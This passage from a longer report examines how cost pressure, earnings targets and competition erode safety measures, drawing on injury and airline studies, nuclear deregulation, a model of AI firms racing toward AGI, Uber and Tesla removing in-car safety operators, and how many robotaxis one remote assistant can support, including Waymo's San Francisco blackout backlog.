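| Cohn and Wardlaw | 25,053 yearly records from 7,918 US workplaces, 2002–2009 | Debt higher by 22% of the company's assets | 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the following year |
| Caskey and Ozel | 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 US companies, 2002–2011 | Profit met or only just beat forecasts | 5% to 15% more injuries |

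The estimated effects are moderate. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, Rose's estimate implies 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The main estimate falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years, which counts against the idea that some managers are simply good at both profit and safety.

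The link between profit and accidents came mostly from smaller airlines, and profit had no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. Rose suggests that big airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may watch them more closely, which leaves them less freedom to vary what they spend. Data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 fit this explanation. At small airlines, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. But airlines differ in how readily they report incidents, so the accident figures are more reliable.

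Debt is an imperfect measure of tight money, because companies with heavy machinery can borrow more against it, and that machinery is also dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 the US government briefly let companies bring home foreign profits at a low tax rate. In 2008 some companies had large debts falling due just as banks stopped lending. Throughout the 2000s, changes in the oil price made oil companies richer or poorer, which also affected their businesses unrelated to oil. In all three cases, injuries moved in the opposite direction from cash.

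The tax change gave the average affected company access to foreign profits worth about 4% of its assets, and injuries at those companies fell by roughly 2.4% relative to similar workplaces elsewhere. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 oil companies, and in the 2008 test the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis. But unrelated flaws are unlikely to have produced the same result in all three tests. Cohn and Wardlaw also discuss an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. They point out that the study had a small sample and counted only violations, and that a company can spend less on safety without breaking a rule.

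Higher wage costs might have similar effects. MIT Sloan's *Minimum Wage Increases and Workplace Injuries* describes research in which injuries rose, mainly in low-paid jobs, after minimum wage increases. The extra injuries cancelled out an estimated 10% to 20% of the benefit of the higher wages.

### Pressure from targets and from growth

Caskey and Ozel found that about one in 24 employees was injured each year at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies. The others included companies that missed their forecasts, some of which were presumably doing badly, so poor finances alone don't seem to explain the difference. Injuries were highest where a little extra saving or effort could determine whether a company met its target.

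eBay's share price fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their research. At companies that only just met their targets, injuries were higher where managers had cut easily adjusted spending, which probably includes training and oversight, and where each worker produced more. This looks like cutback and dilution happening together.

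Airlines show a similar pattern. According to Brigham Young University, Madsen studied 133 of them between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. This complicates Rose's finding, because Madsen's result implies that an airline whose profits had collapsed would be safer than one slightly short of its goal. The two studies cover different periods and use different measures of performance, so both findings may be correct for their own data.

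*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries and invested more in safety, so attention from investors isn't harmful in itself. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised employers' insurance costs, and among companies that did a lot of business with the government. In each setting, an injury is more likely to have consequences that managers notice.

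Safety can also suffer when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used changes in world metal prices to study American mines. A price rise gives a mine more cash, which it could spend on safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. The second effect was stronger, and injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially when prices rose. Changes that brought in cash without making production more valuable reduced injuries.

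The mines are probably a better comparison for a fast-growing technology company than the struggling airlines. The company may have plenty of money, but safety work still takes up engineers who could be building a product that customers are waiting for.

### Nuclear plants that competition did not make less safe

From the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the buyers had to accept the market price, and critics expected them to spend less on safety.

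*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned power changes all became less common at the sold reactors, even though these plants also produced more electricity. The size of the improvement is uncertain because dangerous events are rare at nuclear plants.

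Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, dispute that safety improved. After they corrected what they saw as problems in the emergency shutdown data, the effect of the sales was much smaller, and when they left out 2008 and 2009, it was indistinguishable from zero. It seems safest to conclude only that safety didn't get worse, which is still strong evidence against the claim that commercial pressure always erodes it.

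Hausman attributes the result to the cost of an outage. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market it earned a large profit for every hour it operated. An unsafe event could shut it down for weeks, which gave the new owners a direct reason to pay for good maintenance. The old utilities could pass their costs on to customers, so they may have cared less about lost hours.

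The explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman doubts that the result would hold under weaker rules. Owners don't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability. The owner of a plant that is about to close has few future profits to protect and might skip repairs. Hausman's data cover small events, but the worst risk, a major accident, is too rare to measure.

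Few of these conditions hold for content moderation or AI safety monitoring. A social media platform keeps running after its reviewers miss a threat, and users rarely know which company's reviewers were overworked. Driverless cars come closer to the nuclear case, because a regulator can withdraw a permit after a crash and stop the whole business.

### Tight budgets also postpone one-time purchases

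A company can save little by cutting a safety barrier it has already installed, but it can save money by not buying a new one. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and put part of the blame on a decision not to replace a worn valve, a one-time purchase, because of pressure to cut costs.

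Companies are tempted to postpone safety spending because doing so frees far more cash this year than it ultimately saves. Suppose new safety equipment costs $3 million and the company pays 8% interest on its loans. Waiting a year saves only $240,000 in interest, but it improves this year's cash position by the full $3 million. A company worried about surviving until next year, or about meeting a target at the end of this one, will care far more about the larger figure, and it can use the same reasoning to postpone again the following year.

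Sometimes even a cheap one-time fix doesn't get done. The Lima refinery was burning off butane it could have used. Members of one team had known for eight years how to stop this, and most of the equipment was already on site. When they finally did the work, it took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Repenning and Sterman attributed the delay to a belief that there was no time for improvements. Cutting recurring work can delay one-time work too, because it leads to urgent repairs that leave staff no time to install anything new.

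The injury studies can't separate recurring safety spending from one-off purchases. Cohn and Wardlaw's list of safety spending includes training, supervision and enforcement, but also safer machines and replacements for worn ones. The link between debt and injuries was stronger in industries with a lot of physical equipment, at 7.7% compared with 5.6% for the same increase in debt. This could be because companies short of money put off replacing machines, or because they serviced them less often. There is therefore better evidence that tight money weakens safety than that recurring measures are cut first.

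### Rivals in a race

Competition can lead companies to put less into safety even when none of them is short of money. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by the political economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. In it, several companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Being first is extremely valuable, but an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the losers of the race. As more companies enter, each one puts a smaller share of its resources into safety.

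A much simpler game than theirs shows how this can happen. Let each of n companies put a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A company's chance of winning is its own speed divided by everyone's combined speed. If it wins, its system is safe with probability 1 − s, and an unsafe system earns nothing. Each company chooses s to maximise

s(1 − s) / (s + the combined speed of its rivals).

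When all n companies choose in this way, each puts a share of n / (2n − 1) into safety. A company with one rival spends 67% on safety, compared with 56% with four rivals and 53% with nine. When there are few rivals, a company that speeds up noticeably raises the combined speed it is competing against, so it gains less from each extra bit of effort. This effect almost disappears as the field grows, so cutting safety brings a better return. Most of the fall in safety spending happens with the first few rivals, but that is a result of this simple game and needn't hold in the Chicago model or in reality.

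In the Chicago model, a catastrophe harms everyone, so a company may keep racing even when it expects AGI to do more harm than good, because staying out would not protect it from a rival's mistake. When there are few competitors, extra resources can improve safety because they let a company afford both speed and safety. These results are theoretical and concern safety's share of a budget, so they don't show whether companies would cut monitoring, testing or something else. Spending on safety can also rise while its share falls. A company that doubles its budget while lowering the safety share from 20% to 15% spends 50% more on safety, although it may have far more work to cover.

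Competition may also make an industry less safe by driving the more careful companies out of business, even if no manager cuts safety spending. Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* describes research on more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon between 1989 and 2014. Those that provided safe workplaces were more likely to go out of business. Safe and unsafe companies may have differed in other ways, though, so safety may not have been the reason. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates had lower market values afterwards, which points in the other direction.

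### When a cut is efficient

Some safety spending isn't worth its cost. In the accident example, cutting inspections to save $1.5 million loses the company money because it raises the risk by two percentage points. The company would break even if the risk rose by 1.5 points. If the risk rose only from 1% to 2%, the cut would add $1 million a year to the average cost of accidents and leave the company $0.5 million better off, even if the company paid for all the harm. Keeping the inspections would then also prevent less harm than spending the same $1.5 million on a more effective safety measure, if one were available.

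Safety budgets can also contain waste. Du Pont was spending more on maintenance than its best competitors and getting less for it, and the plants that improved ended up spending less. The buyers of the nuclear reactors produced more electricity with no measurable loss of safety. An economist could reasonably argue that tight money sometimes forces a company to ask which reviews, tests and inspections catch anything, a question good managers should have asked earlier. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge this, and note that such efficiency gains would make the harm from financial pressure harder to detect in their data. They still found more injuries, so the gains did not, on average, cancel out the harm in the companies they studied.

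Companies can cut safety spending more safely when failures are frequent and fall on the company itself. A delivery firm that services its vans less often will know within months whether more of them break down. A company that reduces protection against a once-in-fifty-years disaster won't find out that way, so it has to watch for smaller warnings. In the 1980s, the airlines in Rose's study had about 3 accidents and 87 reported incidents per million departures. An airline that tracked incidents therefore had nearly thirty times as many events to learn from, but it had to keep paying people to report and study them.

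## What happened when self-driving companies took safety drivers out of their cars?

A safety driver sits in a self-driving car, monitors it and takes over when it makes a mistake. The company pays for every hour, and the protection ends when the person gets out. Unlike most recurring safety measures, safety drivers are ones that companies plan to eliminate, because they want to sell rides in driverless taxis. Uber went from two people in each test car to one in 2017, and Tesla began carrying passengers with no employee in the car in January 2026.

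### Uber goes from two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two operators. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. A new tablet on the dashboard had made the note-taking simpler, and Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car let it run more test cars.

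The remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The operator also no longer had a colleague in the car who might spot a hazard or object to phone use.

On 18 March 2018, about five months after the change, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

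The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and other, and after each switch it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them. The company was relying on the operator to compensate for gaps like this.

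If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away only 12% of the time. The benefit of a second operator is hard to estimate, because a second operator with a laptop also looks down a lot, but an operator is much less likely to watch television with a colleague beside her.

People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine gets better. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Keeping someone attentive in those conditions takes supervision, but Uber's managers usually checked in-car camera footage only after someone reported a possible violation. The company couldn't document how often they checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained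 the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the Tempe operator, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Better checks would have been cheap. Uber employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching ten minutes of video from every operator each week would have taken about 42 hours, roughly one full-time job. This would probably have caught anyone who used a phone as much as this operator did that night.

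### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo emergency braking system that Uber had disabled could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

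Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. When its software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second in case of a false alarm. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision by then, the software didn't brake hard even to soften the impact. In Tempe, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually a fraction of a second before the operator took the wheel, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

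Uber disabled the Volvo system because its radar and Uber's interfered with each other and the Volvo's brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber did it to save money. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radar and worked with Volvo on rules for which command took priority, and the two systems then ran together. The Volvo system needed almost no upkeep, but it stopped protecting anyone when Uber modified the car. Without it, safety depended more on the operator, so removing the second operator was riskier than it would have been in an ordinary Volvo.

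Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people, and neither could spend more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. This substitution improved protection because software now monitored the driver continuously and supervisors only had to review the moments it flagged.

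### Tesla removes its safety monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Each carried an employee whom Tesla calls a safety monitor. In October its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected "no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin" by the end of the year, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*. The first rides without a monitor came on 22 January 2026, three weeks after that date. Other Tesla cars reportedly trailed some of these robotaxis. If so, Tesla had moved some of its human supervision to another car rather than ending it.

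The driverless service stayed small for months. About 20 cars were running without monitors in early June, according to the Chinese news report *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026). Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had 577. Musk had planned to have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025, but said he was waiting for a new version of the driving software before expanding further.

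Driverless service then expanded quickly. By July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida with unsupervised service, although the company's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that total driverless mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to one million by 3 September. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) put the total at close to two million by the end of that month. That implies up to 37,000 miles a day in September, or very roughly 180 to 370 cars if each covered 100 to 200 miles a day.

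On 3 September Tesla also began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The next day NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, announced that it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). The agency later sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the car met federal safety standards. The missing wheel makes it harder to bring back a safety driver. Uber could put a second operator back into its Volvos within months, and Tesla could do the same with its Model Y robotaxis, but a monitor in a Cybercab would have no wheel to steer with.

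### Did the cars crash more often without monitors?

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in Tesla's filings from July 2025 to September 2026 (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). Nineteen happened with a safety monitor in the car and 24 without. The crashes without a monitor began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

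The driverless cars' mileage grew faster than their crashes, although Motorhead calls the increase in crashes a surge. The table compares mileage and crashes, using an estimate of 800,000 miles for the early period, when the cars had monitors.

| Period | Monitor in the car? | Crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Yes | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
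| January to July 2026 | No | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 |
| August and September 2026 | No | 15 | 1,600,000 | 107,000 |
| All driverless service to September 2026 | No | 24 | 2,000,000 | 83,000 |

On these figures, driverless cars crashed less often per mile than cars with monitors, and their record improved over the summer. The comparison is too weak to show that removing the monitors made the cars safer, or even that it did no harm. With so few crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash with monitors and from 56,000 to 130,000 without. The software and the cities also changed between the periods. The mileage dates don't match the crash months exactly, and late filings could add to the September count.

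The mileage with monitors is especially uncertain. According to Fortune (2026), the 800,000 figure combines about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November with an estimate of further driving until mid-January. TechSpot used roughly 500,000 miles for July to November. Tesla's chart of paid miles also combines Austin and the Bay Area. By October 2025, its Austin cars had covered about 250,000 miles and its Bay Area cars, which had a person at the wheel, about one million, according to VectorShift's summary of a call with investors. All 14 crashes happened in Austin. If the Austin cars had continued at their early pace, they would have covered only about 425,000 miles by mid-January and crashed once every 30,000 miles. However, paid miles leave out driving between passengers, so counting all miles would lower the crash rate.

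Comparisons with human drivers depend on which crashes count. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) cites an average of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for US drivers, or about one per 200,000 if minor unreported collisions are included. The second figure is fairer because Tesla's filings also include minor collisions. By that standard, the robotaxis crashed about 3.5 times as often as people with monitors and 2.4 times as often without them. But robotaxis drive mainly in cities, where collisions are more common, and a crash isn't necessarily the car's fault. In 33 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, another vehicle hit the Uber.

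The crashes also vary a great deal in severity. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a case that Tesla reported as involving hospitalisation, in which the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later said they had sought medical care. Tesla's own descriptions can be too generous. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI cited 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" in July 2026. Motorhead's count includes six driverless crashes by the end of June. None appears to have injured anyone, so the claim may be defensible, but only if "notable" excludes collisions without injuries.

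Crash reports also omit how often monitors had to step in, which would best show whether the cars were ready. If a monitor prevents nine crashes and fails to prevent a tenth, only one crash appears in the reports, though the car would have had ten without the monitor. Until at least February 2026, Tesla had the descriptions of its crashes withheld from the public as confidential business information, so outsiders couldn't judge who was at fault or what the monitor had done.

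Some human control has moved out of the car. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote Tesla employee was driving, three of them after 22 January. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the employee took control. A car with nobody inside may therefore still depend on a person, who has to judge the road through cameras. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, contain no similar case.

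### Was taking people out of the cars erosion?

Self-driving cars could eventually prevent many crashes, and a company would have little reason to build them if it kept a safety driver in every car forever. Removing the driver therefore counts as erosion only if the company does it before it has good evidence that the car can drive safely without one.

Uber fairly clearly eroded a safeguard when it removed the second operator. Its software was still under development and relied on the operator in emergencies, and the tablet replaced only the second operator's note-taking. The self-driving unit had no safety department or formal safety plan at the time, and the NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had reduced the safeguards on its public tests.

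Tesla's case is harder to judge. In its favour, it began with a few cars and kept the driverless fleet at about 20 for more than four months. The available crash figures don't show that the cars became more dangerous per mile. But Musk had announced the deadline before the company had the results, and Tesla reported five crashes in December and January, as it was preparing to remove the monitors. The estimated crash rate was then several times the human average, even with an employee in each car. Tesla may have had better internal evidence, but the public record did not show that its cars were ready.

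There is also not enough mileage yet to say much about the worst crashes. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. Two million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about one per 670,000 miles, which is more than a hundred times the national average. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, so it has far more evidence about rare events. It has also recalled more than 1,200 cars because of software that let them hit gates and chains, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

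### Cost, growth and deadlines

The only motive Uber gave the NTSB was growth. With one person in each car instead of two, the same staff could run twice as many cars, so the change was a form of dilution. It presumably reduced wage costs per mile too, but the investigation report has no figures.

The deadline is the best-documented pressure on Tesla, but it wasn't the only consideration, since the company missed it and then expanded slowly. Musk's 2025 pay award also creates a financial incentive to grow without monitors, because it counts robotaxis in commercial service as vehicles delivered only if they are unsupervised. A few hundred cars make almost no difference to a total of 9.7 million, but a large fleet would make one.

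The evidence that cost pressure led Tesla to remove its safety monitors is circumstantial. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that operating profit was 1.4% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and that third-quarter operating profit was 56% lower than a year earlier as spending on AI and robots rose. But Tesla started removing the monitors in January, before the worst of these results, when it had about $44 billion in cash and short-term investments.

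The monitors' wages were also too small to matter much then. If a monitor costs $30 an hour and a car runs 16 hours a day, that comes to about $175,000 a year per car, or $3.5 million for 20 cars. Tesla's operating expenses were $4.4 billion in the second quarter alone. For 100,000 cars, fewer than Tesla says it can build in a year at its Cybercab factory, the same wages would be $17.5 billion a year, though Tesla wouldn't save all of that because driverless cars still need people to help them remotely. Cost therefore explains why Tesla wants to run robotaxis without monitors, but probably not why it started in January 2026.

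## How many driverless cars can one remote assistant support?

A robotaxi company that removes the safety driver still pays people to help its cars remotely. Each car needs help only now and then, so one remote assistant can support many cars, and the company saves wages by assigning more cars to each assistant. This becomes dilution if the cars then wait longer for an answer. Whether they do depends on how often they need help and whether many need it at once.

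### How a request reaches a person

At most companies, assistants advise the car but can't drive it. If one of Aurora's driverless trucks gets no reply, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The document is one of seven letters that self-driving companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026.

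According to Waymo's letter, when a car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a question to a shared pool of assistants. The system assigns the question to a free assistant with the right training, who reviews the situation and sends back an answer or a suggested path. The car's software follows or rejects the advice, and the assistant returns to the pool. Waymo says the exchange takes seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of questions before anyone answers.

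Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a car is clean, but others take much longer. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Waymo reserves collisions, contact with the police and towing for a senior team based in the United States. Tesla goes further than the other companies by letting its assistants drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

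### Cruise and Waymo compared

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had one assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. If they averaged 15 mph and needed help every 4 to 5 miles, a session lasted roughly 20 to 50 seconds on average.

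The New York Times reported a much higher figure for Cruise, 1.5 workers per vehicle (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2023). That figure covers the whole operations staff, while the lower one counts only the assistants on duty at one moment. Filling one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so Cruise would have employed only 0.2 to 0.3 assistants per car. Most of the 1.5 workers per vehicle must therefore have done other work.

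Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, which appears to be less than half as many assistants per car as Cruise had. About half of Waymo's assistants were in the Philippines.

But the 3,000 cars include cars that were charging, parked or under repair. Together, Waymo's cars drove a little over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If a car in service averages 12 to 20 mph, including stops, then roughly 1,200 to 2,000 cars were on the road at a typical moment, and each assistant would have supported 17 to 28 of them. If Cruise's figure also counted only cars in service, the two companies' ratios were fairly close.

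Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that so few people could not be driving so many cars. That seems right, because if each assistant helps one car at a time, 70 people can help at most 3.5% to 6% of the cars on the road at once. But that limit is no lower than the 2% to 4% Cruise reported, so the headcount doesn't show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. The same article says Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, a rule they have since loosened.

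Waymo's fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October 2026 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). The February count of assistants appears to be the latest Waymo has published. If 70 were still on duty, there would be one for every 57 to 64 cars in the fleet. Waymo said in February that its cars were making fewer requests per mile as the software improved, and that it would adjust staffing to match.

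### Why a bigger fleet needs fewer assistants per car

A company can use fewer assistants per car as its fleet grows without making the cars wait longer, because the number of simultaneous requests varies proportionally less in a larger fleet. Two or three extra requests at the same moment can occupy every assistant in a fleet of 100 cars, but they hardly matter in a fleet of 3,000.

Call the average number of cars receiving help at once a. It equals the number of cars on the road multiplied by the share of time each one needs help. The actual number varies around a, and if the requests are independent of each other, a typical variation is about the square root of a. A common rule for staffing call centres adds twice that amount as a reserve:

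staff needed ≈ a + 2√a

Companies don't disclose how often their cars need help, so suppose each car needs it 2% of the time. With 100 cars, the average number needing help at once, a, is 2, and the company needs 2 + 2√2, or about 5 assistants. With 3,000 cars, a is 60, and the company needs 60 + 2√60, or about 76.

| Cars on the road | Assistants busy on average | Assistants needed | Cars per assistant | Rise in requests that would occupy everyone |
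|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 150% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 29 | 34 | 45% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 76 | 39 | 27% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 440 | 45 | 10% |

The cars in the larger fleet also get slightly better service, although each assistant supports nearly twice as many cars. About 6% of requests would wait in the fleet of 100 and about 3% in the fleet of 3,000, according to the standard queueing formula for call centres. If a session lasts 30 seconds, delayed requests would wait about 10 seconds on average in the small fleet and 2 seconds in the large one.

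The rule fits Cruise's figures reasonably well. For 400 cars that need help 4% of the time, it gives 24 assistants, or one for every 17 cars. At 2% it gives 14, or one for every 29.

Better software can let each assistant support even more cars with no loss of service. If each car needed help only 1% of the time, 3,000 cars would need about 41 assistants, or one for every 73. But if the rate stayed at 2% and the company expanded to 4,000 cars without hiring, an average of 80 cars would need help at once, and 76 assistants could never catch up. An outsider who sees only the number of cars per assistant can't tell whether the software has improved or the assistants are overloaded.

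Remote assistance costs little per car once no employee rides inside. At $30 an hour, the wage assumed earlier for Tesla's safety monitors, an assistant shared by 20 cars costs $1.50 per car for each hour of driving. Sharing the assistant among 40 cars would save 75 cents of that. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in 2023 that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit" in reducing remote assistance much further. But across 3,000 cars running 16 hours a day, 75 cents an hour adds up to about $13 million a year, enough to interest a company under cost pressure.

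The last column of the table shows the disadvantage of a large, efficient pool. The small company's five assistants are busy only 40% of the time, so they could handle two and a half times the usual number of requests. The 76 assistants are busy 79% of the time, so a rise of little more than a quarter would overwhelm them. A rise of that size is very unlikely in a large fleet when requests arrive independently, but it can happen when one event makes hundreds of cars request help at the same time.

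### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stood still at intersections while they waited for a reply.

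Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state commission that regulates robotaxi services. Some signals went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began sending more cars to park or return to their depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that the count includes ordinary traffic jams and cars held up by other drivers, so not every stop was due to a slow answer.

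The queue formula shows how quickly such a backlog can build. Suppose 400 cars in the invented fleet of 3,000 are in a blackout, and each sends an extra request every five minutes that takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, 60 of the fleet's 76 assistants are already busy, and the extra requests would occupy another 40, so the fleet would need at least 100. The assistants receive 200 requests a minute and can answer 152. After three minutes, nearly 150 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about a minute to reach a person. If one pool of assistants serves every city, cars hundreds of miles from the blackout wait as well.

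City staff had to deal with some of the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance on its way to a call met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars by hand, but the city's records show at least four. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout itself.

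A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers called the line five times during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

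Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said the episode appeared to reflect an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He argued that cars are often programmed to stop and ask for help when uncertain, so the company has to be ready for many of them to do so at once. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thought remote assistance should be regulated.

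Waymo told the state commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals correctly. But the timeline supports Koopman. Signals had been failing for five hours before the surge, and Waymo then took almost another hour to suspend the service.

Waymo's fixes also suggest that part of the problem was management. It has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and was adjusting them to suit its present size.

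The second fix lets software make some decisions on its own that a person used to confirm. This may well be an improvement, since a car waiting in an intersection is also a hazard. An outsider would need to know how often the assistants' answers had changed what the cars did to judge whether it is, and Waymo treats that figure as confidential.

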